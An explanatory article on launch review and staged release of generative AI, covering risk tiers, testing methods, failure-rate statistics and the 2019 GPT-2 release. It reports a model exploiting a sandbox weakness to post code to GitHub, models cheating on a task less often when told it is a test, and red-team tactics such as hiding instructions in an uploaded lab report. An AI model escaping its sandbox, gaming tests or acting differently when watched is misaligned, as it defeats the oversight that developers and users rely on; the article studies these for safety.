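# How companies decide when to launch generative AI products: risk review, pre-launch testing and gradual release

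## How a company decides that an AI product may launch

Generative AI is software that produces new text, images, audio or video on request. Companies that sell it usually put a new product through a launch review, an internal check of whether they have found the product's risks and reduced them enough to release it. Some laws now require parts of this review, but for many products the company still chooses the tests, sets the passing standard and decides whether to launch. Many companies say they use written principles and a scale of risk. A review often leads to a limited release before a full one.

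### What the product is, and why it is hard to test

Microsoft's *Responsible AI Transparency Report 2026* sorts the company's AI technology into three layers, and a company can launch a product at any of them. The bottom layer is the model, a trained system that takes in a prompt (the user's request) and computes a reply. A platform service gives developers the tools to adapt models, connect them to data and run them. An application, such as a chatbot on a phone, is what most people see, and it may combine several models, some from other companies, with filters and a search tool. The risks differ between layers, and the same model may be used in both a tool that rewords emails and one that answers questions about chest pain.

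A chatbot is harder to test than a tax calculator, where the tester knows the right result for each input and can rerun the same test after every change. Users can type any sentence in any language into a chatbot, so nobody can list all the possible inputs, and many have no single right answer. Most chatbots also pick each next word partly at random, so the same question can get a good answer one time and a poor one the next. Microsoft says consistent, comprehensive safety testing is difficult partly because modern AI systems are "inherently probabilistic." The *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework* (2024), a version of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology's (NIST) general framework written for generative AI, adds that results shift with small changes in a prompt's wording and that people use these systems in very different settings. This probably widens the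 gap between test scores and real use.

Generative AI can also make false statements in fluent, confident prose, which users are much more likely to miss than a program crash. NIST calls this confabulation (the everyday word is hallucination) and attributes it to the design of the models, which approximate the statistical patterns of their training data and so produce sentences that are often true and sometimes false.

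### A health chatbot enters review

Suppose a company wants to sell a chatbot that answers health questions, reads lab results users upload and suggests whether to see a doctor. It pays another company for access to the underlying model. The company and all its figures are invented, but the steps are typical.

The sales side starts with a go-to-market plan, which sets out who may buy the product, in which countries, at what price, with what advertising claims and on what date. Launch review runs alongside this plan and can change it. For example, a reviewer may limit a chatbot's first release to adults if they are worried about its effect on teenagers, or delay the launch in Mexico if they doubt the quality of its Spanish.

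Review begins with an intake form, on which the product manager states what the chatbot does, who will use it, whether it handles medical records, whether it can take actions such as booking an appointment, and which model it runs on. Factual questions work better than "Is this product risky?" because the person filling in the form may know little about AI risk and has a launch date to meet. Microsoft uses a few such questions to determine which requirements apply to a launch.

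The review office uses the answers to assign a risk tier, the level of assessed risk that determines how much testing a launch needs and who must approve it. The invented company has three tiers.

| Risk tier | Example | Testing before release | Who approves |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | Tool that rewords staff emails | Standard automated tests | Head of the product team |
| Medium | Shopping assistant that can see past orders | Automated tests, internal red teaming, privacy check | Product head and a reviewer from outside the team |
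| High | Health chatbot | All of the above, plus clinicians and user trials | Committee of senior executives |

The factors NIST suggests for drawing up tiers include the scope for malicious use, harm to public safety or fundamental rights, psychological effects such as emotional entanglement with the system, heavier effects on some groups than on others, and unreliable performance over time. The health chatbot raises concern on nearly all of them. A tier can also go out of date. If the company had started with a general chatbot and added the health features a year later, the old tier would no longer fit. NIST advises companies to reassess the risks whenever they adapt a model to a new domain.

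Next, engineers, a lawyer and several clinicians list the harms the chatbot could cause. They can start from NIST's twelve broad risks, which include confabulation, loss of data privacy, harmful bias and easier access to knowledge about chemical or biological weapons. A useful list names more specific harms. The chatbot might tell a person with signs of a stroke to lie down, invent a dose, or show one user's lab results to another. A user with an eating disorder might persuade it to provide a starvation diet, or a lonely user might come to depend on it and stop calling the doctor. The list should also include cases where users leave out important information. In its account of Copilot Health, a real product of this kind, Microsoft gives the example of a user who asks about calf pain and does not mention a recent long-haul flight. For each harm, the team estimates how likely it is, how bad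 it would be and who would suffer it.

### Four kinds of test

Automated evaluation is the cheapest method. Engineers feed the chatbot thousands of prepared prompts and use software, often a second AI model, to score the replies. The team here might use 5,000 case descriptions that doctors have already sorted by urgency, and count how often the chatbot recommends waiting when the doctors would have called an ambulance. The team can repeat the test to compare each new version with the last. How useful the score is depends on how closely the prompts resemble real use. NIST cautions that a system that does well on exams designed for humans, such as professional licensing exams, may not be reliable in that profession. The AI model scoring the replies can also be wrong, and researchers at Microsoft found significant gaps in the validity of such scoring.

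In red teaming, testers deliberately try to make a system fail or cause harm. One tester might pose as a nurse to learn a lethal dose, another might hide an instruction to the chatbot inside an uploaded lab report, and a third might press it over forty messages until it stops refusing. NIST describes red teams of ordinary users, specialists, a mix of both, and people working with AI tools. Ordinary users bring varied experience and are most useful in large numbers, while a specialist such as a pharmacist can recognise a dangerous dose that a layperson would miss. A successful attack proves that a failure is possible, but it is poor evidence of how often the failure will happen, since red teamers do not behave like typical customers. NIST advises further analysis before a company bases decisions on red-team findings.

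In expert review, clinicians read ordinary conversations and judge whether the advice is accurate, whether the chatbot asked the right follow-up questions and whether the tone suits a frightened person. The review is slow and clinicians disagree with one another, but it catches replies that give bad advice even though every sentence is true. NIST recommends that people directly involved in developing a model not run structured feedback exercises on it, including red teaming. Some companies also bring in an external evaluator to test the model or check the company's safety claims.

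In user trials, testers give the chatbot to its intended users and record what they do next. An accurate reply can still fail if users take "see a doctor soon" to mean "some time next month". NIST calls a structured version "field testing", in which the organisers simulate the conditions of real use. If such trials involve large groups, testers can estimate how likely a harm is, which red teaming rarely allows.

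### From test results to release

The team addresses the failures with safeguards, which are measures that reduce risk. It restricts medical answers to vetted sources, makes the chatbot ask about symptoms before it gives advice, adds a filter that displays an emergency number, and checks users' ages. Then it tests again, because safeguards can cause new failures. For example, a filter that blocks all discussion of overdoses will also block a parent seeking help for a child who has swallowed a box of tablets.

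Somebody then has to judge the residual risk, which is the risk that remains after this. Say the chatbot still fails to urge emergency care in 1 of every 2,000 conversations about symptoms. A full launch would bring a million such conversations a month, and about 500 failures. A trial with 5,000 users who each ask about symptoms twice a month would bring 10,000 conversations and about 5 failures. The error rate is the same, but the full launch exposes a hundred times as many people. The harm from those 500 failures also depends on what people would have done without the chatbot. Some would have called a doctor, while others would have trusted a worse website.

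NIST recommends using minimum thresholds in the "go" or "no-go" decision, and recording which risks the company could not measure and why. It makes sense to set the thresholds before the results arrive, because a team that has already booked its advertising is likely to find reasons to accept a poor result.

At sign-off, the approvers named for the tier read the test results, the list of remaining risks and any objections. They can approve the launch, attach conditions, send the product back or refuse it. Here the committee approves a preview (a release to chosen or self-selected early users) and sets conditions for general availability (the release to all eligible customers). A small first release exposes fewer people to the product's risks while the company learns how it behaves in real use. Microsoft released Copilot Health this way, first opening a waitlist for early users (*Introducing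 Copilot Health*) and later widening access to a preview for adult subscribers in the United States.

Staff then monitor complaints, flagged conversations and incidents, and compare them with the forecast. If the preview produces 50 missed emergencies a month where the team expected 5, the tests were wrong and no longer justify the approval. The company may then roll back the release, which means withdrawing it and restoring the earlier version. NIST advises companies to write down in advance what would justify switching a system off, who must be told and what users can use instead. A rollback is easy while the product runs on the company's own servers, but a company cannot recall copies of a model it has published for download.

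### Risk scores and written principles

Companies describe these reviews as "risk-based" and "principles-driven". In a risk-based review, scrutiny increases with the likelihood and severity of harm, which matches NIST's definition of risk as a combination of an event's probability and the magnitude of its consequences. In a principles-driven review, reviewers use the company's written values, such as fairness, privacy and safety, to decide what counts as harm and what the company will not do at all.

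Risk scores are of little use until someone has decided what counts as a harm. If a lonely user talks to a chatbot for two hours a day, the sales department may count that as success, and no estimate of probability can show whether dependence belongs on the list of harms. Scores also encourage trade-offs that a company may want to forbid. For example, selling users' symptoms to insurers might bring in a great deal of money with only a small chance of injury to any one person. A written rule against selling health data rules this out.

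Principles alone don't settle practical questions. "Safety comes first" applies equally to the email tool and the health chatbot, and a manager can't work out from it how many clinicians to hire or who must approve the launch. Principles can also conflict, as when a company must choose between keeping conversations so that staff can spot users in danger and deleting them to protect privacy. Reviewers then need to estimate how many crises monitoring would catch and how many people a leak would expose, so they still have to assess likelihood and severity.

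### The NIST functions

Much of the vocabulary for this work comes from NIST's *AI Risk Management Framework*, a voluntary guide released in January 2023. It has four functions. Mapping means establishing what a system is for, whom it affects and what could go wrong, as the chatbot team did with its intake form and list of harms. Measuring means testing and assessing those risks. Managing means choosing a response to each risk (reduce it, transfer it, avoid it or accept it) and continuing to monitor after release. Governing means setting the policies, responsibilities and limits, including risk tiers, that apply to all of a company's products.

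The 2024 version for generative AI suggests actions for these functions but lets each organisation decide how much risk to accept, so two companies could follow it faithfully and reach opposite decisions about the same chatbot. NIST also limited that version to risks for which evidence already existed, leaving out speculative risks from more advanced systems. NIST (2026) has since published a draft successor, the SI Risk Management Framework 2.0, which keeps the four functions.

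### Frontier safety frameworks

Developers of the most capable models handle the gravest risks under a separate document, called a frontier safety framework. It contains the developer's published rules on which dangerous capabilities it tests for, such as the ability to help someone make a biological weapon or carry out a major cyberattack, and what it does when a model reaches them. Microsoft describes its own rules in the OECD's *Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework*, under which AI developers report how they manage risk. Models that Microsoft rates as high or critical risk receive further review and safeguards before deployment. If Microsoft cannot sufficiently reduce a risk, it has committed to pausing development and deployment.

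Such a framework covers the model, whatever product uses it. Its testers check whether the model could guide a novice through making a pathogen, which matters as much for a coding assistant as for a health chatbot. The product reviewers check whether this chatbot would tell a stroke patient to go to bed. A good result on one question is weak evidence on the other. A small model with no dangerous capabilities can give terrible medical advice, while a model with an excellent grasp of biology may be a good health adviser and need strong safeguards because that same knowledge could be misused. The invented company did not build its model, so it would look for the capability test results in the developer's system card, the document in which a developer reports tests, limits and safeguards. It would have to run the tests on stroke symptoms itself.

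## Why release gradually, and what testing can show beforehand

The committee that reviewed the invented health chatbot approved a preview because tests could not establish how the product would behave in public. This is a gradual release, one made in steps that each depend on the results of the last. Many companies use a phased rollout, in which they offer the same product to more users, customers or countries at each step.

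The first reason to release gradually is that some harms appear only in use. OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, began giving outside developers access to its language models in June 2020. About two years later it reported that misuse often took different forms from those it had feared most. In July 2026 it described a newer model, designed to work unattended for long periods, that some of its staff were using. During one task the model spent an hour finding a weakness in its sandbox (a sealed-off computing environment), then exploited it to post code to the public site GitHub. OpenAI's tests before deployment had missed failures of this kind.

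A small first step also limits the damage: for the health chatbot, about 5 missed emergencies a month instead of 500.

Early evidence is useful only if the company can change its plans in response. OpenAI paused internal use of the new model, turned the observed failures into tests and added a monitor that can pause a session, then restored access. It found that better results on those tests led to safer behaviour in production. A company that has already fixed the date of every later step still limits its early losses, but it cannot act on what it learns.

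The company must also be able to roll the release back. It can't do this once it has published the model's weights, the numbers produced by training that are needed to run the model. People who download the weights can also remove the safeguards, so the company has to take any precautions before publishing them.

### What a clean test proves

Say a chatbot fails in a fraction p of conversations, and testers run n independent conversations. Each goes well with probability 1 − p, so all of them go well with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the failure rate at which a spotless result would occur only 5% of the time:

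(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is very close to −p, so np ≈ 3 and p ≈ 3/n. Statisticians call this the rule of three.

After 10,000 clean tests, the upper bound is 3 failures in 10,000 conversations. A service with 100 million conversations a day could therefore have 30,000 failures a day and be consistent with the tests. If the company opened it to only 1% of that traffic, that upper bound would be 300 failures a day. The true rate may be far lower, or zero, but 10,000 tests can't establish that. To lower the bound to one in a million, testers would need 3 million clean conversations, and a person or software would have to check each one.

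A rollout can supply numbers on that scale. The table gives the daily failures at two possible rates, and the time needed for a 95% chance of seeing at least one failure at the lower rate.

| Share of traffic | Conversations a day | Failures a day at 3 in 10,000 | Failures a day at 1 in a million | Time to a 95% chance of one failure at 1 in a million |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1 million | 300 | 1 | 3 days |
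| 10% | 10 million | 3,000 | 10 | About 7 hours |
| 100% | 100 million | 30,000 | 100 | About 43 minutes |

A one-in-a-million fault causes about three failures in three days at 1% of traffic, compared with about 300 at full launch. But a full launch would also produce its first failure much sooner, so how many failures a gradual release prevents depends on how slowly the company reacts. If staff could spot a failure and roll back the release instantly, both launches would cause about the same number of failures. If they need a week, the 1% stage causes about 7 failures and the full launch about 700. If users report only one failure in ten, the 1% stage has to last 30 days for the company to have a 95% chance of receiving a report.

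A week of release at 1% with no observed failures covers 7 million conversations. By the rule of three, this lowers the upper bound on failures at full launch from 30,000 a day to about 43, provided that staff would have noticed any failure.

The formula assumes that the tests are independent. If engineers produce 10,000 prompts by rewording 200 questions, they may have little more than 200 independent tests, and the bound is then nearer 1.5% than 0.03%. The formula also assumes that test conversations resemble real ones and that the model behaves the same way in both. The assumption about behaviour is now doubtful for some advanced models. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, examines their internal workings for signs that they are treating a situation as a test. In 43% of audit transcripts for Claude Mythos 5.2, it found signs strong enough to connect that awareness to a concrete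 choice, up from 36% for Claude Opus 5.5. cheema (2026) objects in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* that the company gave little indication of how, or how much, the awareness changes behaviour.

A small experiment suggests that a model can behave much better when told it is being tested. peralice (2026), in *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, gave Claude Fable 5.2 a task designed to tempt it into cheating. The model took a shortcut in 34% of runs, but in only 7% when the prompt began with a line identifying the task as part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. The figures for Fable 5.1 were 57% and 53%. The experiment covered one task and took a few days, and peralice calls the result tentative. If the pattern is common, a test that finds no cheating may partly reflect how easily the model could recognise it as a test.

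### Forecasting failures too rare to see

Testers can get more from a small test set by asking each question many times. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, call the share of replies that show a given behaviour the question's elicitation probability. A model may refuse two questions on the first try, even though it would give a harmful answer to one once in fifty attempts and to the other once in a million. Small probabilities add up over many questions. If users send 100,000 questions, each with a one-in-100,000 chance of a harmful answer, the chance of at least one harmful answer is about 63%.

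The method takes the ten questions with the highest elicitation probabilities and converts each probability p into a score, −log(−log p). Extreme value theory, the branch of statistics engineers use to estimate the height of a hundred-year flood from a few decades of records, suggests that the top scores will rise in a straight line with the logarithm of the number of questions. Jones and colleagues fit that line and extend it to estimate the highest elicitation probability in a much larger set of questions.

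The researchers tested this forecasting method on requests for instructions to make 10 dangerous chemicals and 9 biological substances. Another model generated 100,000 questions, and the researchers used 100 to 1,000 of them to forecast the worst result among 10,000 to 90,000. Forecasts came within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time, and 86% when 900 questions were used to forecast for 90,000. They were too low in 34% of cases, compared with 72% for a simpler statistical curve. Underestimates are the more dangerous error because they could persuade a company to launch. The average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, a factor of about 50, so some forecasts missed by far more than a factor of ten.

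Most of these experiments measured the probability of one specific harmful sentence, which takes little compute. In a smaller trial that sampled whole replies, the forecasts were right 75% of the time about whether the worst question would succeed in more than half of attempts. Sampling at that scale takes a lot of compute. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) describes a method that needs less. It steers a copy of the model towards the harmful behaviour, samples from that copy and corrects the estimate for the steering.

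These forecasts extend to at most a thousand times the size of the test set. Jones and colleagues assume that later questions come from the same mix as the earlier ones, and they did not test the forecasts against attackers who change tactics in response to the model. They suggest drawing test questions from past usage or a small beta test, and updating the forecast while the product runs. A preview would therefore improve the forecast as well as limit harm.

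### When waiting pays

Acemoglu and Lensman (2024), in *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, ask how fast a whole economy should adopt a technology like generative AI. In their model, each sector can keep an old technology or switch to a new one that improves faster. Nobody knows at the start whether the new technology will turn out to have seriously harmful uses, which they call a disaster. If it does, some sectors that have switched will be unable to switch back, and the damage will be greater the more capable the technology has become.

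Every year without a disaster makes one less likely. In one example, the initial probability of a disaster is 20%, and if one is going to happen, it takes 20 years on average. After 20 years without one, the probability has fallen to about 8%. A sector should switch to the new technology once its immediate gain in output exceeds the expected loss, which depends on the chance of a disaster, the chance of being unable to switch back, and the size of the damage. Sectors with little to lose therefore switch first, and adoption typically starts slowly and then accelerates.

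Full adoption in the example takes about 40 years, assuming damage of one to five times a sector's output and a 50% chance that a sector cannot switch back. It takes almost 60 years if the new technology grows at 3.8% a year instead of 2.6%. Faster growth raises the potential damage, and it also means a short delay sacrifices less because the benefits keep growing in the meantime. When the damage is small, faster growth favours quicker adoption. Acemoglu and Lensman stress that the true values are highly uncertain, so the 40-year figure is an illustration.

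Their model supports only part of the case for gradual release. They assume that society learns about the danger at the same speed however many sectors have adopted the technology, so in the model a small release limits exposure but does not speed up learning. They note that if people learn about misuse from early use, experiments in a few sectors may be justified, but that early use may also increase the risk.

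In the model, firms that bear only part of the damage adopt too early, which is also a reason to doubt a company's own choice of pace. One remedy in the paper is a regulatory sandbox, which lets low-damage sectors adopt freely and makes the others wait until a set date. Risk tiers within a company work similarly, except that the company itself sets the tiers.

### Iterative deployment and its critics

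OpenAI claims that it learns from releasing its systems, an approach it calls iterative deployment. *How we think about safety and alignment* says the approach is meant to improve understanding of safety and misuse, give society time to adapt, and put AI's benefits into people's hands. The company once expected artificial general intelligence, AI able to do any task a human can, to arrive suddenly. It now expects a series of increasingly useful systems, in which "the way to make the next system safe" is to learn from the current one. OpenAI links the older view to its caution over GPT-2, a text generator that it at first withheld in 2019.

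The central question is how far lessons from one model apply to the next. Models before the one in the GitHub incident had stopped when the sandbox blocked them, so longer experience with them would not have revealed the problem. OpenAI cites the episode as support for iterative deployment, and limited use did reveal the failure. The episode is also a reason to start again with a small group of users for each much more capable model, however well the previous one behaved.

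In *Why we should regulate AI before deployment*, the European think tank CFG also starts from the premise that dangerous capabilities can stay hidden until a system is in real use, but it concludes that regulators should step in before development begins. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced models, agreed in *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment* (2025) that testing before release can prevent many harms. But it pointed out that before then, a developer's own staff could misuse a model, the model could act against its developer's intentions, or thieves could steal its weights. A careful public rollout would come too late to prevent these harms.

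Holding a model back from the public can widen the gap between what a company uses and what outsiders can examine. *Beware delaying public deployment* opposes such delays unless the company also delays development and internal use. In *If it's not safe for the public*, Brinton proposes letting AI companies use only publicly released models for their internal research. This rule would give companies a strong reason to release sooner, which is a drawback if the model is unsafe.

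### Where small steps fall short

Releasing a product to 1% of users cuts accidental failures by about 99% compared with a full launch, but it may reduce deliberate misuse much less. Attackers can join a preview under false names, or wait for the full launch, so that the early data shows no sign of them. Where a single misuse could be catastrophic, as with instructions for a biological weapon, a company needs strong safeguards before the first stage of release. It may also choose trusted access, which means releasing the model or its riskier abilities only to vetted users.

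Early users often differ from the people who will use the product after a full launch. People who join a waitlist tend to like technology and forgive its faults, and a preview limited to adults can't show how a chatbot responds to teenagers. A company can largely solve this by picking 1% of eligible users at random, but volunteers are easier to recruit and have agreed to try something unfinished.

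Some harms take longer to appear than a release stage lasts. A two-week preview can't reveal a dependence that develops over six months. Excessive flattery, the fault that led OpenAI to withdraw a ChatGPT update in April 2025, may please users in each conversation and still harm them over time. Other harms depend on how many people use the product at once. Employers will hardly notice if one job applicant in a hundred has AI write the cover letter, but if everyone does, employers will learn very little from the letters. Withdrawing a product may also fail in practice. Acemoglu and Lensman suggest that schools might be unable to give up language models even after it became clear that the models harmed learning.

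Delaying a release can also harm people. If the health chatbot at full scale would persuade 2,000 people a month to seek emergency care they would otherwise have put off, a preview a hundredth of the size would reach only 20 of them. In the abstract of *The Freeze Paradox*, a 2026 talk at QCon San Francisco, two Netflix employees argue that blanket release freezes hold up bug fixes and security patches, then let a backlog of changes through all at once. This is a reason for review offices to exempt urgent repairs from the normal schedule.

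A company loses more by delaying when it has competitors. Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, reports that Anthropic postponed the start of training for its next model by at least six weeks, mainly to secure the weights and improve alignment work. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, called this a substantial delay when leading US companies are rarely more than a few months apart. If a rival doesn't wait, it can take the delaying company's customers and leave the public no safer. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, argues that good practice can spread too, because other companies copy whatever wins recruits. The pressure he describes seems more likely to spread cheap precautions than ones that mean losing months of sales.

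Gradual release also affects who benefits first. Large customers and people in rich countries may get access several months early, while others wait for a version in their language. Unequal access can sometimes be justified, as when a company lets security teams find software weaknesses before attackers get the same tool. But a company that picks early users for their commercial value will learn little about how well the product works for everyone else.

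### Evidence or a fixed wait

A company can move to the next step when the evidence meets a standard, or after a set time. In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, a proposal of November 30, 2026, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman argue for limits on how capable AI becomes relative to people. Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that they want AI companies to agree on the limits and put adequate safeguards in place before each step up. With an evidence standard, a company can release a well-understood product quickly and hold back a dangerous one indefinitely. This depends on tests that measure the right thing and on a judge who can resist pressure to meet a launch date.

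A fixed wait requires less judgement. *Delaying Internal Deployments Until After X Days of Safety Testing* (annawang, 2026) proposes that developers test every new version of a covered model for a minimum period before staff use it for anything else. The rule would cover models substantially more capable than the last one to complete its wait. The wait would start when the developer files a hash, a short fingerprint of the exact weights, with an auditor. It would last 10 days at first and might rise to 90, since some problems emerge only in long tasks or among many cooperating AI agents. Training could continue during the wait, partly because a ban would encourage developers to submit fewer versions for testing. In an emergency, the auditor could release one named version early to deal with a specific incident, such as damage that another model is already causing.

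Under the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, at least 20 business days is appropriate for most evaluations of severe risks, according to *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models*. METR got access to OpenAI's GPT-5 four weeks before its release in August 2025, apparently the longest documented period among recent models. The first wait in annawang's plan would be much shorter, at 10 days, but it would apply before internal use, when many companies face no required wait.

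Amodei's proposed wait has a different purpose, which is to stop AI from speeding up its own development too quickly. He suggests that companies wait 60 to 90 days before using a significantly more capable model to improve future ones. Anthropic is trying a 14-day wait. Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, estimate that a 60-day wait would postpone superintelligence by only about four months and a 14-day wait by 37 days, because researchers would keep using the previous model, which is only slightly worse. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, compares the 14-day offer to slowing a car from 90 to 85 km/h in thick fog near a precipice, when the driver ought to stop.

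Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, welcomes waiting periods but wants longer ones. He also doubts that anyone can avoid contested judgements about whether a model is safe enough, given current risk assessment. That doubt is the best argument for a fixed wait, because an impatient manager can reinterpret a test result more easily than a date. But a company could satisfy a 90-day rule while running only a handful of tests, and the rule would delay a harmless product as long as a dangerous one.

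A launch plan can require both a minimum time and a minimum amount of evidence. In the rollout example, three days at 1% gave a 95% chance of seeing a one-in-a-million failure. If only half the expected users use the product, the chance after three days is 78%, and the company should keep the stage open for another three days to reach 95%.

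## GPT-2 and the staged release of 2019

OpenAI tried an early form of gradual release in 2019 with GPT-2, a text generator that continued whatever passage a user typed in. The company, then a nonprofit research lab, announced the model on 14 February but published only a small version. It released larger versions in steps until November. Publishing a series of increasingly capable models in this way is called a staged release.

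OpenAI trained GPT-2 on 8 million web pages to predict the next word. On familiar topics such as Brexit, about half of its attempts at writing were reasonable. It did worse on technical subjects, and it sometimes wrote about fires burning under water. OpenAI's announcement, *Better language models and their implications* (2019), listed four possible misuses: writing misleading news, impersonating people online, automating abusive or faked social media posts, and automating spam and phishing.

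### Four versions in nine months

The versions differed in their number of parameters, or weights. Those with more parameters produced more coherent text, so OpenAI treated size as a rough guide to risk.

| Date in 2019 | Parameters | Why OpenAI released this version |
|---|---|---|
| 14 February | 124 million | To let researchers experiment while it withheld the full model |
| May | 355 million | Much less risk than the full model, and many groups could already train something similar |
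| 20 August | 774 million | Next step in the plan, after three months of research with partners |
| 5 November | 1.5 billion | Only slightly more convincing than the August version, no strong evidence of misuse, and useful for research on detection |

OpenAI first gave the three smaller sizes as 117, 345 and 762 million. The table uses its later figures.

In February OpenAI set no dates for further releases and promised only to discuss its strategy again in six months. It adopted the staged plan in May, weighing factors such as how easily people could get coherent text from each model size, how much human help the model needed, how soon others might publish something similar, and what misuse it had seen or experts suspected. It announced no threshold for any of these factors, so outsiders could not tell what result would have stopped the next release.

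The August announcement, OpenAI's *GPT-2: 6-month follow-up* (2019), mostly gave reasons for caution. People often believed the model's text, and it was hard to detect with software. OpenAI wrote that the research on credibility had made it more cautious about releasing language models, but it published the 774-million-parameter version the same day. It planned to release the full model within a few months unless a partner's findings or misuse of the new version gave it reason not to.

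By November 2019 other groups had published larger language models, which left less reason to hold GPT-2 back. OpenAI said it had kept to its original steps to give later developers a test case of a complete staged release. The model was now available, but it kept much of its reputation as dangerous. The Next Web reported the release under the headline "Remember that scary AI text-generator that was too dangerous to release ..." (2019).

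### What researchers studied between releases

From May, OpenAI shared the two largest versions with selected partners in AI and security research. It also published about 250,000 text samples for each model and sampling setting, so other researchers could study the full model's output without having the model.

Sarah Kreps and Miles McCain of Cornell University tested whether people believed news articles written by GPT-2. In one group, 72% judged them credible, compared with 83% for real articles from the *New York Times*. OpenAI explained that a person had generated the samples and periodically selected some to show participants, to imitate a disinformation team. The 72% therefore reflects the person's selection as well as the model's writing, and unselected output would probably have scored lower.

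The Cornell researchers also asked people to rate the credibility of text from different versions out of 10. The 355-million version (released in May) scored 6.07, the 774-million version (August) 6.72 and the full model 6.91. OpenAI cited the last gain of only 0.19 points as a reason to release the full model. The gain from May to August was more than three times as large. If a company compares each release only with the one before, small increases can add up to a large one that nobody has approved as a whole. In November, though, the August version was the right comparison for estimating added harm, because nobody could withdraw it.

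OpenAI trained another language model to tell GPT-2's output from ordinary web text. It detected about 95% of text from the full model. OpenAI considered this too low for a detector used alone, and had estimated in August that a deployed system would need to be 99.9% to 99.99% accurate. The required accuracy is so high because people write most text. Suppose a website receives a million posts, 10,000 of them machine-written, and the detector classifies 95% of each kind correctly. It would flag 9,500 machine-written posts and 49,500 human ones, so people would have written about five in six of the flagged posts. At 99.9% accuracy, it would flag 9,990 machine-written posts and 990 human ones.

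Text from larger models was harder to detect. Detection also became less accurate after fine-tuning (further training on a chosen set of texts). A team at the University of Texas at Austin studied this problem. OpenAI published its detector to help such research, while acknowledging that this would also help people evade detection.

To study deliberate misuse, researchers at the Middlebury Institute's Center on Terrorism, Extremism, and Counterterrorism fine-tuned GPT-2 on white supremacist, Marxist, jihadist and anarchist material. The resulting models could write propaganda for each ideology. This showed that an extremist group could do the same, but not that any group had done so. A University of Oregon team developed tests for bias, and OpenAI included its own probes for gender, racial and religious bias in a model card published with GPT-2.

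By November, OpenAI had looked for misuse outside the laboratory and found no strong evidence of it. It had seen people discuss using GPT-2 for spam and phishing, but had found no code, instructions or actual cases. OpenAI had a limited view of how the models were used because people ran the downloaded copies on their own machines. It had neither the count of uses nor the good chance of noticing each failure that the rule of three requires.

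### Objections and replies

Many researchers suspected a publicity stunt. VentureBeat reported in February 2019 that François Chollet, who created the programming library Keras, was among those making this charge. OpenAI had briefed journalists before the announcement on condition that they all published at the same time. EFF, a digital rights group, complained that a few journalists had been able to use the full model while academics could not, and that OpenAI had published a list of general risks without rigorously assessing them.

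OpenAI replied that it had never claimed to know that GPT-2 was dangerous. According to The Next Web, the company said it was not sure the model was safe and was worried about text generators in general. In its February announcement, OpenAI had likewise called the decision an experiment and admitted that it might be wrong. Few of the headlines conveyed that doubt, and other researchers could not correct them without access to the model.

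A second complaint was that OpenAI was closing off science. The company had described its decision as "responsible disclosure", a computer security practice in which a researcher who finds a flaw in a program tells the maker, waits for a repair and then publishes. EFF objected that no maker could repair society's vulnerability to fake news, and that OpenAI had set no date for publication. EFF asked OpenAI to give academics the full model. The partnerships and later releases met part of this demand.

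In *OpenAI: Please Open Source Your Language Model* (2019), an essay in the online AI magazine The Gradient, Hugh Zhang made a broader case for publication. He distinguished destructive technologies, such as nuclear weapons, from deceptive ones, such as photo editing. He argued that restricting access is the only protection against destructive technologies, but that deceptive ones lose most of their power once the public knows about them. Stalin could erase enemies from photographs because few people knew that photographs could be altered, whereas today everyone has heard of Photoshop. Zhang would have accepted a short delay if OpenAI had committed to a release date.

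His argument works better for fake news than for spam, because spam can be profitable even if nearly everyone recognises it, as long as it is cheap to send. *OpenAI Shouldn't Release Their Full Language Model*, a reply in the same magazine, The Gradient, defended OpenAI, arguing that fake media had never been so easy to make and that people had never relied so much on social media for the truth.

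The third objection was that others could easily copy the model. Anima Anandkumar, then a research director at the chipmaker Nvidia, said that withholding it would do little to stop malicious groups and would mainly hurt students and academics with few resources. OpenAI had conceded in February that some researchers could reproduce its work, but argued that its strategy would limit how many did so at first and give everyone else time to prepare.

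Both sides of the debate over withholding GPT-2 were partly right. By August, OpenAI had spoken with more than five groups that had replicated the model, but none had publicly released a full-size version. OpenAI's decision therefore delayed public access by about six months, partly because other developers also held back their larger models. But Jack Clark, OpenAI's policy director at the time, suspects that withholding the model led to more replications, because more people wanted to prove the company wrong. In *Import AI 375*, Clark (2024) also roughly estimates that training GPT-2 cost $50,000 in 2019 and $250 five years later. With costs falling that fast, withholding the model could only have delayed access to it.

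### Was the danger overrated?

The lack of observed misuse in 2019 is weak evidence for or against staged release. OpenAI would probably have seen the same thing if staging had prevented harm, if the model had been too poor to interest criminals, or if criminals had hidden their use of it. The following years are more informative because anyone could then download the full model.

According to Clark, every misuse on OpenAI's list eventually happened, but mostly with far better systems released much later. The effects so far had been less serious than he expected. The most disruptive use, which OpenAI had not listed, was filling the internet with low-grade text to make money. This suggests that GPT-2 itself posed little danger and that withholding it prevented little harm. Clark also faults the original forecast for having too little evidence behind it. OpenAI had supported its warning about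 fake news with an experiment, but not its warning about impersonation.

OpenAI's caution may have been reasonable even though the danger turned out to be small. In February 2019 the company could not know how people would use a much better text generator, and it could not have taken the weights back after publishing them. If there was a real chance of serious harm, a nine-month delay was a modest burden by comparison, although researchers outside OpenAI bore most of it.

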